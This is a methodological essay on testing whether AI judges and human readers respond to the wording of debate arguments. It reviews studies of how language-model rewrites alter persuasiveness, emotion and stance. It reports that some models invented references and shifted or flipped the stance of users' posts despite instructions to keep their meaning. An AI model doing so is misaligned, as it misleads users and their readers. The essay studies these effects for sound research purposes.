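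Pauli and colleagues ran an early test of how persuasive language changes when models rewrite it. They collected short texts that already used persuasive language, including clickbait, news propaganda, presidential debates, requests for donations, and replies from ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. GPT-4, LLaMA3 and Mixtral rewrote each text to sound either more or less persuasive. For each of the 2,697 pairs, three annotators chose the text that used more persuasive language, with no option to call the two equal, and rated the difference as marginal, moderate or heavy. Agreement between annotators was fairly good for a judgement like this, with a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.61.

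The team converted the annotations to scores from −3 to 3, where a positive score means that the source sounded more persuasive than the rewrite. They trained a model to predict these scores, and its predictions had a correlation of 0.85 with the annotators' averages. They then had five models paraphrase 200 new texts, with a system prompt that said only "You are a helpful assistant" and no instruction about persuasion. The scoring model predicted that each of the five made the texts less persuasive on average.

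Human annotators confirmed this for LLaMA3. They gave a batch of its plain paraphrases a mean score of 1.13, which means the sources sounded a little more than marginally more persuasive than the paraphrases. The scoring model had predicted 0.77, so it got the direction right but underestimated the difference.

The choice of sources probably explains much of this. Those headlines were meant to attract clicks, so a paraphrase in a more ordinary style will usually be milder. The result doesn't show that a plain argument about a bridge would lose force. Such an argument might even gain some, since there is less to tone down.

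The system prompt also had a large effect on persuasiveness scores. When LLaMA3 was prompted to act as a tabloid journalist, its typical plain paraphrase scored as *more* persuasive than the source. When it was prompted to act as a right-wing politician, the score depended on how extreme the politician was, and of the three versions reported, only the centre-right one reduced persuasiveness on average. These scores came from the scoring model and were not checked by annotators. Experimenters who publish their paraphrasing prompt should also publish the system prompt.

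When the models were told to make real ChangeMyView replies more persuasive, the annotators' choices showed no agreement with the instructions. Pauli and colleagues suspect that the jargon in these replies made the task harder for both models and annotators. If models of that period couldn't reliably make an argument more persuasive on request, they were probably no more reliable at keeping its persuasiveness constant.

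### Why "improved" arguments moved the other way

Huber and Niklaus found the opposite effect. They had six models improve student essays and very short argumentative texts, then calculated 57 measures of the results, from word length to coherence. They excluded the two smallest models from the analysis because their output was barely legible. For the other four, persuasion and coherence scores rose on almost every dataset, though one model's persuasion score fell slightly in two cases.

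A language model, prompted to act as a strict writing lecturer, gave these scores on a scale from 1 to 5. As a check, two of the researchers, but no outside readers, compared originals with versions by the largest model, Llama 3.1, without knowing which was which. They preferred Llama's version 79% of the time and agreed with each other on 66% of the texts.

The different instructions are the simplest explanation for the conflict with Pauli's result, since a model told to improve an argument will rewrite it to be more persuasive. The material also differed, and a student essay leaves more room for improvement than a headline that a professional has already refined.

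The two teams also measured different things. Pauli's annotators looked for persuasive *style*. The lecturer prompt covered rhetoric, credibility and whether the text answered opposing views, so a calmer essay could score higher. Llama 3.1 tended to make the tone more neutral while its persuasion scores rose. Pauli's annotators could easily find a rewrite less persuasive even if Huber and Niklaus's model rated it more persuasive.

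"Improve this argument" is a bad instruction for making a paraphrase set, because it can also change the strength of the evidence. In the longer essays, the number of sentences that a classifier labelled as premises fell by between 2.5 and 8.9 per essay. This may overstate the loss, because the classifier was right only 77% of the time, and Llama 3.1 often merged two sentences into one, which lowers the count even if both reasons survive. Invented references are a clearer problem. When an essay cited references, Llama 3.1 sometimes made up more. These look like extra support, so a judge who found the new version more convincing would be responding to evidence that the source never offered.

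### Edits that moved essays in a common direction

Smaller requests can also have large effects, though the best-known evidence needs careful interpretation. Abdulhai and colleagues used 86 essays about self-driving cars that university students had written in 2021, before ChatGPT was released. Each student had received written feedback from an expert and revised the essay. The researchers gave the same drafts and feedback to GPT-5 mini, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Haiku, with five instructions: revise generally, make minimal edits, correct the grammar, complete the essay, or expand it.

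The students' revisions shifted their drafts' embeddings short distances in many directions. The models' revisions shifted them further and in similar directions, into a region that contained none of the human essays. This happened even with the "minimal" and grammar-only instructions.

The full prompts make this less surprising. The "minimal" prompt was to rewrite the essay and keep to a similar word count, so the model could change every sentence. The grammar prompt was to correct only grammar, but the model also received the expert's feedback, some of which was about content. With the feedback, the average shift for grammar edits was 0.033 for Gemini and 0.042 for GPT-5 mini, about three times the 0.012 and 0.013 without it. Most of the shift in these edits therefore seems to come from models acting on the feedback, and a model that only has to correct grammar may change rather little.

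Feedback can't fully explain how much the models changed the essays, because the students had it too and still changed their essays less than the models did in their general revisions. Some of the changes also altered the argument itself. One student had written that the perks of self-driving cars didn't outweigh the cons, so "perhaps America is not ready" for them. In Claude Haiku's grammar edit, the drawbacks don't outweigh the benefits, and America is not ready until the cars can be introduced efficiently. The edit drops "perhaps" and reverses the comparison, so the stated reason now counts against the conclusion.

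Abdulhai and colleagues give examples of such changes but don't count them, so we don't know how common they were. We can't estimate this from embedding distances either, because they are too insensitive to reversals.

### Drift that depends on the topic

Tsirtsis, Rawal and colleagues (2026) found in *AI-Mediated Communication Can Steer Collective Opinion* that the changes in stance from rewriting don't average out over a large set of texts, as random changes would tend to. Nine models rewrote social media posts, or turned single-sentence arguments into posts, on 13 contested topics. The system prompt told every model to keep the user's "voice and meaning". Each text's stance score, from 0 (against) to 1 (in favour), was a weighted average of the scores from five embedding-based classifiers.

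The clearest numbers are the flip rates, which measure how often a text moved from one side to the other. Here are the rates for a small open model and a more recent proprietary model.

| Topic | Gemma 3 12B, against → for | Gemma 3 12B, for → against | GPT-5.6 Luna, against → for | GPT-5.6 Luna, for → against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Feminism | 60.8% | 0.4% | 18.8% | 0.9% |
| Acknowledging climate change | 56.7% | 6.4% | 14.9% | 0.6% |
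| Gun control | 31.6% | 0.2% | 20.8% | 0.6% |
| Death penalty | 0.3% | 21.8% | 1.6% | 11.2% |
| Atheism | 1.3% | 19.3% | 3.6% | 1.5% |

Both models moved texts toward feminism and gun control and away from the death penalty. They differed on atheism, where Gemma often turned sceptical posts into religious ones and GPT-5.6 Luna changed few posts in either direction.

Some of these flips are probably classification errors. On human-written posts about feminism, the combined classifier was right only 82% of the time, although the researchers started from posts it had classified correctly. Other flips are plainly real. Ministral rewrote one sarcastic post about cracking ice, which carried a hashtag calling climate change a hoax, as a sincere appeal for climate action.

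The main analysis included only texts that stayed on their original side. Even among these, Gemma 3 12B shifted the average score on every topic for which it rewrote posts, against atheism and in favour of everything else. In one example, Llama 3.1 turned a feminist's wry remark into a proud declaration, and the score rose from 0.70 to 0.97.

A model's stated opinions only partly predict its drift, so an experimenter cannot rely on asking for them. Tsirtsis and colleagues had the models write statements about each topic and compared the stance of these statements with the average shift. The correlation was 0.41, so stated opinions account for about 17% of the variation in drift. Atheism is the clearest exception, since the models tended to speak favourably about it but to push posts against it.

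The rates would probably be lower with a strict paraphrasing prompt. Users in this study asked for a post to be improved, made more engaging or polished, which conflicts somewhat with preserving its meaning. An entailment check would catch most outright flips. Smaller shifts that leave an argument on the same side are more likely to pass the check, and they could bias a whole experiment. Suppose a model's rewording makes speeches for gun control three points more persuasive and speeches against it three points less persuasive. Generating fifty versions of each speech instead of five would not reduce the average shift. If the experimenter had reworded both sides of the debate with that model, verdicts would move six points toward gun control, assuming that the two effects add up.

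### Changing the emotion and keeping the content

The studies so far let several properties of a text change at once. In *Do Emotions Really Affect Argument Convincingness?*, Chen and Eger (2025) deliberately varied one property, emotion. Each of their 250 tests began with two arguments for the same side of an issue, one emotional and one not. GPT-4o rewrote the emotional argument more calmly and the calm one more emotionally. Annotators then compared a version of one argument with a version of the other and judged which was more convincing and which evoked stronger emotions, with ties allowed.

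Chen and Eger did not ask anyone to compare an argument with its own rewrite, because people have opinions about whether emotion *should* count in an argument, and seeing the two texts side by side might lead them to answer from those opinions. Pauli's annotators saw the source and rewrite together, which suits a question about style better than one about effect.

The annotators' comparisons also tested whether the edits changed what they were meant to change (a manipulation check). In all five datasets, annotators found the emotional rewrites more emotional than the originals and the calm rewrites less emotional. A separate group rated 50 pairs for similarity of content, and the average was 4.5 out of 5. A rating of 4 allowed minor differences in detail, so a few small changes in content probably remained.

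Depending on the dataset, roughly 54% to 62% of convincingness rankings stayed the same when emotional intensity changed, and Chen and Eger conclude that it leaves most judgements unaffected. Where rankings did change, the direction varied by type of text. In parliamentary debates, emotion helped an argument more often than it hurt, by about eight percentage points. In arguments from an online portal, it helped in about 18% of cases and hurt in about as many. In German arguments about health, law, finance and politics, it hurt in 30% of cases and helped in 14%, possibly because these topics call for factual evidence.

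These rankings are a coarse measure. An argument can become noticeably more convincing without being ranked above the other argument, so an unchanged ranking doesn't mean that emotion had no effect. Some of the roughly 40% of rankings that changed are surely noise, because people who judge the same pair twice sometimes change their minds, and the main results include no baseline for how often that happens.

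Noise should help emotional versions about as often as it hurts them, so the difference between the rates of helping and hurting is more informative than the share that stayed the same. This difference was about +8 points in the three sets of parliamentary debates, zero for the online portal, and −16 for the German arguments. The average over all five datasets is close to zero, which would hide an effect in four of them.

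This matters for ordinary paraphrases because models change emotional language without being asked. In the study of student essays, the models' general revisions increased positive words by 37% to 54% and negative words by 24% to 38%, while the students' revisions typically changed each category of emotion by less than 5%.

### Restating a point without adding a reason

Simply restating a point can also persuade. Younis, de Oliveira Fernandes and colleagues (2023), in *Rephrasing is not arguing, but it is still persuasive*, define a rephrase as a reformulation that neither conflicts with the original statement nor gives a reason to accept it. In 30 episodes of the BBC debate programme *Question Time*, rephrasing made up 43% of the links that analysts identified between statements, compared with 48% for giving reasons and 9% for disagreeing.

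In three experiments, Younis and colleagues found that rephrasing can affect how persuasive a message and how trustworthy its speaker seem. Participants saw the original statement and its rephrasing as very similar in content, so they apparently didn't mistake the rephrasing for a new argument. Steve Oswald, one of the researchers, told the Swiss research magazine Horizons in 2023 that reformulating gives a speaker "the aura of an expert".

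A rephrase in this sense comes after the original, while a version in a paraphrase set replaces it, so the experiments don't show that reworded versions differ in persuasiveness. They do show how strength drift could get past the usual checks. A rewriting model might produce "The bridge probably failed because two bolts were missing. In other words, the missing bolts are the likely cause." The second sentence adds no claim, so the source and the version entail each other and no item on the list has changed, but the repetition may still make the writer sound more authoritative. A limit on length would catch many such cases, and a rater could check whether the version makes any point more often than the source does.

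Some rephrases are less harmless, such as those Younis and colleagues call specifications, where the second statement is narrower than the first. In their example, a speaker claims that a tax cut is "the biggest since the 1980s" and then that it is twice as large as before. The second claim adds a quantity, and a paraphrase that did the same would fail the test for evidential strength.

### Measuring persuasiveness

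Having a language model score every version is cheaper than collecting readers' responses. In *Do LLMs Change Their Minds Like Humans?*, Chen, Chen and Li (2026) tested whether such scores can be trusted. They used 3,016 pairs of replies from ChangeMyView. In each pair, the original poster had publicly credited one reply, but not the other, with changing their view. Eight models played the role of the original poster and judged each reply separately.

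The models did little better than chance, with Cohen's kappa between 0.08 and 0.18. The best, GPT-5.5, matched the author in 59% of cases, compared with 50% for guessing. The models agreed with one another much more than with the authors, so a majority vote among models would probably not help much.

People and models differed partly because they responded to different features. Longer replies did better with both, but replies that used different vocabulary from the original post did better with people and worse with models. Assertive words such as "certainly" were linked to slightly more success with people (odds ratio 1.07) and had no reliable link with the models' verdicts. Replies that relied only on emotional appeals persuaded people 42% of the time and models 24% of the time, though there were only about 60 such replies. The models gave more weight than people did to signs of credibility,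 such as professional experience.

These are correlations, and someone who writes "certainly" may also have a better case, so the study doesn't prove that assertive wording persuades. Still, Chen and colleagues give a good reason not to replace readers with models here, because a model's score might not reflect the effect of dropping "probably" from R3, which is the kind of difference an experimenter wants to measure.

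The scores also depend heavily on the prompt. Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite wrongly predicted a change of mind in 38% of all its judgements when it played the author, but in only 9% when it judged the same replies as an outside observer.

| Measure | Where used | What it captures | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Side-by-side rating of persuasive language | Pauli and colleagues | Style | A text can sound persuasive and move nobody |
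| Score from a language model | Huber and Niklaus | How well a text fits the instructions for scoring | Models and people respond to different features |
| Ranking against another argument | Chen and Eger | Which argument readers find more convincing | Misses changes too small to alter the order |
| Public acknowledgement of a changed view | Chen and colleagues | A real effect on one reader | Yes or no only, with no second reader to compare |
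| Probability before and after reading | Debate experiments such as Michael's | How far readers move | Needs many readers for each version |

The last measure is the most useful for a paraphrase set because it is on the same scale as the judges' verdicts. The readers and judges should be different people, so that the same random variation doesn't appear in both the persuasiveness scores and the verdict shifts.

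If readers' changes in probability have a standard deviation of 25 points, then 50 readers per version give a standard error of 3.5 points for one version and 5 points for the difference between two. Reducing the standard error of the difference to 2 points takes about 313 readers per version. Few experimenters can recruit that many for every version in a set, but they can pool versions that share a topic, a side of the debate and a rewriting model, and estimate the average drift for each group. Pooling across topics is riskier, because a model whose rewrites favour one side on gun control and the opposite side on the death penalty could appear to have no drift.

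## Separating a judge's sensitivity to wording from changes in the argument

Suppose 40 judges read the source argument about the bridge and put the probability that the bolts were to blame at 60% on average. Another 40 read R2 and average 68%. The gap has four possible explanations. The second group may happen to contain more people inclined to blame bolts. Judges may react to machine-written prose in general. R2's argument may differ slightly from the source's in a way the checks missed. Or the judges may be responding to R2's particular wording.

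If *Ȳ* is a group's average answer, *s* the source and *v* the version, the verdict shift is

$$\bar Y_v-\bar Y_s = c + d_v + w_v + e_v.$$

Here *c* is an effect common to all of a model's rewrites, *d<sub>v</sub>* is the effect of any change in the claims or reasons, *w<sub>v</sub>* is the effect of the wording when the claims and reasons stay the same, and *e<sub>v</sub>* is noise. Of the two kinds of strength drift, only a change in evidential strength belongs in *d<sub>v</sub>*. If a version gives the same reasons but persuades more people, the difference counts as sensitivity to wording.

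The experiment reveals only the total, so each part needs its own control.

| Part of the shift | In the bridge example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Noise | One group is more inclined to blame bolts | Give two groups the identical text |
| Common effect of rewriting | Judges like or dislike the model's style | Compare reworded versions with each other |
| Drift in one version | "Probably" is missing | Check equivalence, and measure what known alterations do |
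| Sensitivity to wording | "Bolt holes" is clearer than "holes" | None; it is what remains |

The first two controls don't require anyone to decide what the argument means, but the third does. Any change in meaning that the equivalence checks miss will look like sensitivity to wording, so the accuracy of those checks limits how well the last two parts can be separated.

### Measuring the noise

When the judge is a model, an experimenter can measure noise by asking the same question twice. *JudgeSense* (Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang, 2026) did this with 25 language models and 880 items across four kinds of task, such as deciding whether a statement was true or rating the coherence of a summary from 1 to 5. Only the wording of the instruction changed. Each model judged each item twice under one wording and twice under another, such as "Is this statement factually correct?" and "Is the following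 statement accurate?"

The team then subtracted each model's agreement across the two wordings from its agreement with itself when the wording was identical. Claude Haiku, for example, gave the same coherence rating 99.8% of the time when the instruction was identical and 79.2% of the time when it was reworded, a drop of 20.6 percentage points. The average drop across models was 18.1 points for coherence, 5.7 for factual accuracy, 4.5 for choosing the better of two responses and 3.4 for choosing the more relevant of two passages. After the team allowed for the tendency of models from the same company to resemble each other, only the drops for coherence and factual accuracy clearly exceeded two points, the threshold it had set for a meaningful effect. The five-point scale explains much of the drop for coherence, which fell to 7.4 points when the researchers reduced the ratings to "high" and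 "low".

This subtraction works badly for a judge whose answers vary a lot. Let *p<sub>k</sub>* and *q<sub>k</sub>* be the probabilities that the judge gives answer *k* under the first and second wording. Two answers under the first wording agree with probability Σ*p<sub>k</sub>*², two under the second with probability Σ*q<sub>k</sub>*², and one of each with probability Σ*p<sub>k</sub>q<sub>k</sub>*. The expected difference is therefore

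$$\sum_k p_kq_k-\tfrac12\Big(\sum_k p_k^2+\sum_k q_k^2\Big)=-\tfrac12\sum_k (p_k-q_k)^2.$$

A judge might always give the same answer to the same wording but change from "yes" to "no" on one item in ten when the wording changes. Its agreement with itself then drops from 100% when the wording is repeated to 90% when it changes. A second judge might say "yes" to every item with probability 0.6 under one wording and 0.5 under the other. Its share of "yes" answers also falls by ten points, but its agreement only drops from 51% to 50%, so the noisier judge looks ten times as stable by this measure.

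Bellibatlu and colleagues saw something similar when they ran Claude Haiku inside software that fed it items in batches of fifty. On coherence, its self-agreement fell from 99.8% to 68.4%, and the measured drop from rewording shrank from 20.6 to 12.4 points. They therefore declined to interpret any result with self-agreement below 90%, which excluded 11 of their 98 results. Two people who read the same debate will often disagree, so a study of human judges should instead compare average answers, which preserve the size of a shift.

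*Jagged Judges* found that repeating an identical prompt changed the verdict in 1.1% of trials for Claude 4.6 Opus and 11.7% for Grok-4.1 Reasoning, even though the models ran at a setting meant to remove randomness where they allowed it. If Grok changed 12% of its verdicts in a paraphrase experiment, the result would therefore show almost nothing beyond noise. The rate also depended on the task. Averaged over nine models, it was 0.1% for a yes-or-no task about hedging in political answers and 9.0% for one about safety. A baseline from other judges or arguments is therefore a poor substitute for measuring the noise in the experiment itself.

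Neither study tested people, whose second judgment of an argument may be affected by having read it before. A judge who remembers answering 60% may answer 60% again to be consistent, which would hide both noise and sensitivity to wording. Repetition can also be persuasive. *A psychometrics of individual differences in the truth effect* reviews evidence that people rate statements, including statements of opinion, as truer after seeing them before. *Systematic review and meta-analysis of the evidence for an illusory truth effect* counts 361 effect sizes from designs in which the same people rated both new and repeated statements, and only 5 from designs with separate groups. A judge who read the source and then R2 would be in much the same position as the people who rated both. The effect may be weaker when the words change, but an experimenter couldn't easily subtract it.

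Giving each version to a separate group of judges avoids both problems. Each judge can still assess several arguments, as long as they read only one version of each. Having a second group read the identical text is then the human equivalent of repeating a prompt to a model. If answers have a standard deviation of 25 points, the difference between two groups of 40 has a standard error of 5.6 points, so the eight-point gap in the bridge example could easily be noise. The duplicate group helps check that calculation, because two groups may differ by more than the formula predicts if, say, one took part in the morning and the other late at night.

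### What all rewriting has in common

Adding judges reduces noise but not a general reaction to machine-written prose. The most useful idea for removing that reaction comes from work on reward models, which score a language model's answers during training as a stand-in for human preferences. *RATE* (Reber, Richardson and colleagues, 2025) examines how much a particular attribute of a text, such as positive sentiment, raises a reward model's score. A language model asked to change only that attribute also makes other changes, such as correcting typos, so comparing scores before and after the rewrite doesn't isolate the attribute's effect.

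Their solution is to rewrite twice. Let *W* be 1 if a text has the attribute and 0 if it doesn't, let *R*(*y*) be the score of text *y*, and let Re(*y*, *w*) be a rewrite of *y* that sets *W* to *w*. For the *n*<sub>1</sub> texts that start with the attribute, the estimated effect is

$$\hat\tau_1=\frac1{n_1}\sum_{i:\,W_i=1}\Big[R\big(\mathrm{Re}(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0),1)\big)-R\big(\mathrm{Re}(y_i,0)\big)\Big].$$

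For texts that start with the attribute, the first rewrite removes it and the second restores it. The comparison is between these two rewrites and leaves out the original text. For texts that start without the attribute, the first rewrite adds it and the second removes it. The overall effect is the average of the two groups' effects, weighted by the number of texts in each group.

To see why this works, suppose the score has two parts, *r*(*W*, *Z*) for the attribute and everything that rewriting leaves alone, and *q*(ξ) for features that rewriting may disturb. An original with the attribute scores *r*(1, *Z*) + *q*(ξ), its rewrite scores *r*(0, *Z*) + *q*(ξ′), and the rewrite of the rewrite scores *r*(1, *Z*) + *q*(ξ″). Then

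$$\text{original}-\text{rewrite}=r(1,Z)-r(0,Z)+q(\xi)-q(\xi'),$$

$$\text{second rewrite}-\text{rewrite}=r(1,Z)-r(0,Z)+q(\xi'')-q(\xi').$$

In the first line, *q*(ξ) comes from the original author and *q*(ξ′) from the rewriting model, so the difference between them biases the estimate. In the second line, both come from the rewriting model, so they cancel on average.

The cancellation works only if the unrequested changes follow the same distribution whether the model is adding or removing the attribute, and if their effect on the score does not depend on the attribute. The second assumption would fail if, for instance, typos lowered the scores of positive reviews more than those of negative ones.

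Reber and colleagues tested the method on film reviews by measuring the effect of starting with a vowel, which should have no effect on the score. They added typos only to the reviews that started with a vowel. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o's rewrite started with a consonant, had no typos and scored −5.6, so starting with a vowel appears to lower the score by two points when the original is compared with this rewrite. The second rewrite started with a vowel again but still had no typos. It also scored −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives an effect of zero. As they increased the share of misspelled words, the single-rewrite estimate moved further from zero, while the double-rewrite estimate stayed close to it.

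A paraphrase set has no attribute to switch off and on, but the same reasoning suggests comparing the reworded versions with each other instead of with the human-written source. For two versions *v* and *v′* by the same model,

$$\bar Y_v-\bar Y_{v'}=(d_v-d_{v'})+(w_v-w_{v'})+(e_v-e_{v'}).$$

The common effect *c* has dropped out. This method adapts RATE, but Reber and colleagues neither proposed nor tested this version. A version closer to RATE would have the model reword the source and then reword the result back towards the source's phrasing, but Belem and colleagues found that chained rewrites can make a text sound steadily more certain.

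The adaptation similarly requires that the model's habits affect both versions to the same extent on average, and that judges' reactions to those habits not depend on the other changes. The first assumption is doubtful when one version is a light edit and the other a heavy one. The heavy edit probably contains more of the model's style, so it is safer to compare versions within a size bin.

Suppose judges who read the source give it 60% on average, and judges who read four rewritten versions give them averages of 65%, 67%, 68% and 72%. Most of the gap between the source and the versions could come from a single effect of rewriting, such as a smoother style, because the versions average 68% and none is more than four points from that. Comparing each version only with the source gives shifts of 5, 7, 8 and 12 points, which could be mistaken for considerable sensitivity to wording.

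The difference could also come from a quirk of the source. With only one argument, the experimenter can't tell whether judges like the model's prose or found the source confusing. Over twenty or more arguments, such quirks should roughly average out, so the mean difference between versions and sources becomes a reasonable estimate of *c*.

Comparing the versions with each other also misses any change in meaning they share. If the model drops "probably" from all four, they will match each other but all overstate the claim. The experiment therefore still needs a group that reads the source, and every version needs checking against the source.

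### Testing whether the judges read the argument

A judge that ignores the argument will be perfectly stable under rewording. In the two-candidate tasks of JudgeSense's first release, the correct candidate always came first, so a model that always answered "A" looked both accurate and consistent. Most models got a perfect stability score on those tasks. The current release shows each pair in both orders.

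*Auditing Failure Attribution* (Xu and Gao, 2026) used better controls. Xu and Gao gave models the log of an AI agent's attempt at a household task in a text game and asked which step caused the failure. Each 30-step log contained one planted error. In one log, the agent had to put a cellphone in a desk but decided that a CD was an acceptable substitute.

In 285 logs, another model reworded the agent's reasoning at the faulty step. In a control condition, it reworded the preceding step. If the judges recognised errors by their phrasing, their accuracy should fall only in the first condition.

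| Judge | Original | Faulty step reworded | Step before reworded |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 61.1% | 62.5% | 59.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 58.6% | 58.9% | 58.2% |

None of these changes was statistically distinguishable from zero. Xu and Gao read 60 of the reworded pairs, judged 56 equivalent, and found only minor differences in the other four. Finding no material changes in 60 pairs still leaves an upper bound of about 4.9% on their true rate, by the formula for a clean audit.

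When Xu and Gao deleted the reasoning from the logs, accuracy fell by 43.7 points for GPT-4.1 and 42.1 for Claude Sonnet 5. (These figures cover all 311 logs, including those with the error at the first step.) The judges depended heavily on the reasoning, so ignoring it can't explain why they did equally well when its wording changed.

One reservation is that the rewording was moderate. A simple program that looked only at the words in each step found the error in all 285 original logs, and still found it in 273 after the faulty step was reworded. Another is that steady accuracy can hide changes in individual verdicts. After the faulty step was reworded, GPT-4.1 named a different step in 44 of the 285 logs. Of these changes, 16 corrected a mistake, 12 introduced one, and 16 replaced one wrong answer with another. Rewording the preceding step instead changed 37 answers, so most of the 44 changes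 probably had little to do with the wording of the error. Running the original logs again would have shown how many were noise.

A debate experiment can copy this design. In a long speech about the bridge, one group of judges could read a version that rewords only the inspectors' finding, while another group reads a version with an equally large edit to a sentence about the weather that week. If verdicts shift only in the first group, judges are responding to how the speaker words the evidence. If verdicts shift equally in both groups, judges are more likely reacting to the edited prose in general.

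The experiment should also include versions that deliberately change the argument. The crudest would delete the inspectors' finding. If that doesn't lower the probability that judges assign to the bolts, they weren't using the finding, and their stability under paraphrase isn't evidence of careful judgement. Smaller changes are also useful, especially ones the checks might miss, like R3. They show how much dropping a "probably" changes verdicts, which helps estimate how much undetected drift could distort the results. Separate groups of judges should see these altered versions, which should stay out of the paraphrase set.

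### Versions as a sample of possible wordings

An experiment with one large edit of one argument can't show what large edits generally do, because another large edit might have had the opposite effect. Many earlier experiments on political rhetoric had a similar limitation, because they used a single text to represent a whole type of rhetoric. *The Variable Persuasiveness of Political Rhetoric* (Blumenau and Lauderdale, 2021) instead used 24 texts for each of 14 rhetorical elements, such as metaphor, appeals to expertise and comparisons with other countries. Each element had one text for each side of 12 British policy issues, for a total of 336 arguments. The 3,317 participants saw pairs of arguments on the same issue and chose the more persuasive one or called them about equal. Each argument appeared in about 79 comparisons.

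They modelled the strength of argument *j* as

$$\alpha_j=\delta_{\text{issue, side}}+\mu_{\text{element}}+\nu_j.$$

The first term accounts for some positions being easier to defend than others, the second is the average effect of the rhetorical element, and ν<sub>*j*</sub> is the effect specific to that text. The average effects differed only modestly, with appeals to expertise among the strongest and metaphors and personal attacks the weakest. Texts that used the same element varied much more. Some comparisons with other countries were among the most persuasive arguments in the study and others among the least, so a researcher who tested only one could have judged the element very effective or very ineffective.

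A second experiment with 6,600 other people showed that the differences weren't just noise in the ratings. Blumenau and Lauderdale paired the strongest arguments on one side of each issue with the weakest on the other. For a sugar tax, switching which side had the strong arguments changed support by 19 percentage points.

Their texts differed in content, so the size of this variation is not evidence about paraphrases, but the same design can be used for them. A rewriting model could have produced thousands of faithful rewordings of the bridge argument, and the experimenter usually wants to draw conclusions about all of them from the dozen in the set. Statisticians therefore call wording a random factor. *Choosing the correlation structure of mixed effect models for experiments with stimuli* (2019) explains that the researcher doesn't have to draw the texts at random, as long as other texts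 would have served equally well.

Treating versions as fixed leads to a narrower conclusion. JudgeSense used five wordings per task, and Bellibatlu and colleagues state that their results describe sensitivity to those wordings only. That limit is unsatisfying for a debate experiment because a trained debater wouldn't restrict itself to the experimenter's wordings.

### A mixed model for the verdicts

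A mixed model estimates average effects and random variation together. *Judges matter more than papers in post-publication research assessment* (2026) has a simple example, in which each rating depends on an overall average, a random amount for the paper and a random amount for the judge's severity. An experiment on rewording needs a few more terms. Let *Y<sub>ijv</sub>* be the probability that judge *i* gives after reading version *v* of argument *j*:

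$$Y_{ijv}=\beta_0+c\,r_{jv}+\beta_1m_{jv}+a_j+u_{jv}+b_i+\varepsilon_{ijv}.$$

- *r<sub>jv</sub>* is 1 for a reworded version and 0 for a source, so *c* is the common effect of rewriting.
- *m<sub>jv</sub>* is the edit magnitude, such as the translation edit rate, and is 0 for a source.
- *a<sub>j</sub>* allows some arguments to be more convincing than others.
- *u<sub>jv</sub>* is the effect peculiar to one text. It contains both drift and sensitivity to wording.
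- *b<sub>i</sub>* allows some judges to give higher probabilities in general.
- ε<sub>*ijv*</sub> is everything else that varies from one answer to the next.

In the notation of the statistical language R, this is:

```
probability ~ rewritten + magnitude + (1|argument) + (1|argument:version) + (1|judge)
```

A logistic version of the same model works for yes-or-no verdicts. The analyst also has to code every answer in the same direction, for example as the probability that the speaker's conclusion is true.

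The coefficient β<sub>1</sub> measures only whether larger edits push verdicts in a consistent direction, as they might if judges liked the model's style and heavy edits contained more of it. If large edits raised some verdicts by ten points and lowered others by ten, β<sub>1</sub> could be about zero even though judges were very sensitive to the size of the edit.

To detect this, the model has to let the spread of *u<sub>jv</sub>* depend on edit magnitude. Blumenau and Lauderdale estimated a separate spread for each rhetorical element, and an experimenter could do the same for each size bin. If the standard deviation is three points among small edits and nine among large ones, judges react more strongly to large edits, whatever the value of β<sub>1</sub>. (Drift also tends to increase with edit size, so some of the extra spread may come from changes in the argument.)

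The model can include features such as length and readability alongside edit magnitude. Blumenau and Lauderdale added seven such features, and only length had a clear effect, with longer arguments seeming somewhat more persuasive. An experiment with only one text per condition can't adjust for these features, because every feature of the text changes at once.

### How much the versions really differ

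A simpler calculation gives nearly the same answer when every version has the same number of judges. Suppose the average verdicts on the versions of one argument have a standard deviation of 0.10, or ten percentage points. Forty judges read each version, and individual answers to the same version have a standard deviation of 0.25. Even if all the versions were equally persuasive, their averages would vary because each comes from only 40 people. The variance from this source is

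$$\frac{0.25^2}{40}\approx 0.0016.$$

The observed variance is 0.10², or 0.01. Variances of independent parts add, so subtracting the noise leaves the variance of the versions' true averages:

$$0.01-0.0016=0.0084,\qquad \sqrt{0.0084}\approx 0.092.$$

The versions really differ, with a standard deviation of about nine points. This figure excludes the effect common to all the rewrites, because the calculation compares reworded versions only with each other.

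The correction is small here, but it wouldn't be with fewer judges. With ten judges per version, the noise variance would be 0.0063, and the same true differences would produce an observed standard deviation of about 0.12. Skipping the subtraction would then overstate the differences by about a third. With 40 judges per version, an observed standard deviation of 0.04 would be no more than chance produces.

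The gap between the highest-scoring and lowest-scoring versions is even more misleading. If twelve versions were equally persuasive and each had 40 judges, noise alone would typically put the highest average about 13 points above the lowest, so a gap of that size would not show that rewording shifts verdicts.

The estimate of nine points is uncertain. If it comes from twelve versions and the true differences follow a bell curve, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 6 to 17 points. With fifty versions, it would be about 7 to 12. Adding judges per version would barely narrow the interval, since noise is already a small part of the total. This is another reason to collect many versions with moderate groups of judges instead of a few versions with large groups.

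### How much of the difference could be drift

The remaining 0.0084 still includes both drift and sensitivity to wording, and further subtraction can't separate them. In the first release of JudgeSense, one wording of the factual question reversed what "yes" and "no" meant, which made every judge look less stable than it was. For the current release, a script confirms that the two wordings in each pair have the same answer options and that neither inverts the question, but nobody independently checked whether the two wordings in each of the forty pairs ask for the same judgement. *Jagged Judges* avoids paraphrases in its own stability tests partly because a reworded policy can differ subtly in meaning.

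An experimenter can at least estimate how much drift would be needed to explain the result. Suppose a share *p* of the accepted versions has an altered argument, and each alteration moves verdicts by δ in the same direction. This adds a variance of

$$p(1-p)\,\delta^2.$$

In the earlier example, 3.8% of the versions that passed a single automatic check still changed the argument. If the deliberately altered versions in the experiment move verdicts by ten points, undetected ones might do the same. The formula then gives about 0.0004, or 4% of the 0.0084, so drift would explain only a small part of the total. Among large edits that passed the same check, 12.9% changed the argument. If those changes moved verdicts by 20 points, they would contribute about 0.0045, more than half of the total.

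The weak point is δ, because alterations that escape careful raters are probably subtler than planted ones and may move judges less, though nobody knows how much less. A rough cross-check is to repeat the analysis without any version that drew even one objection from a rater. If the standard deviation stays near nine points, undetected changes of the same kind are unlikely to be responsible for most of it. If it falls to four, those changes may well account for most of the original spread. The experimenter has to plan this second analysis before seeing the verdicts, for the same reason as the original checks.

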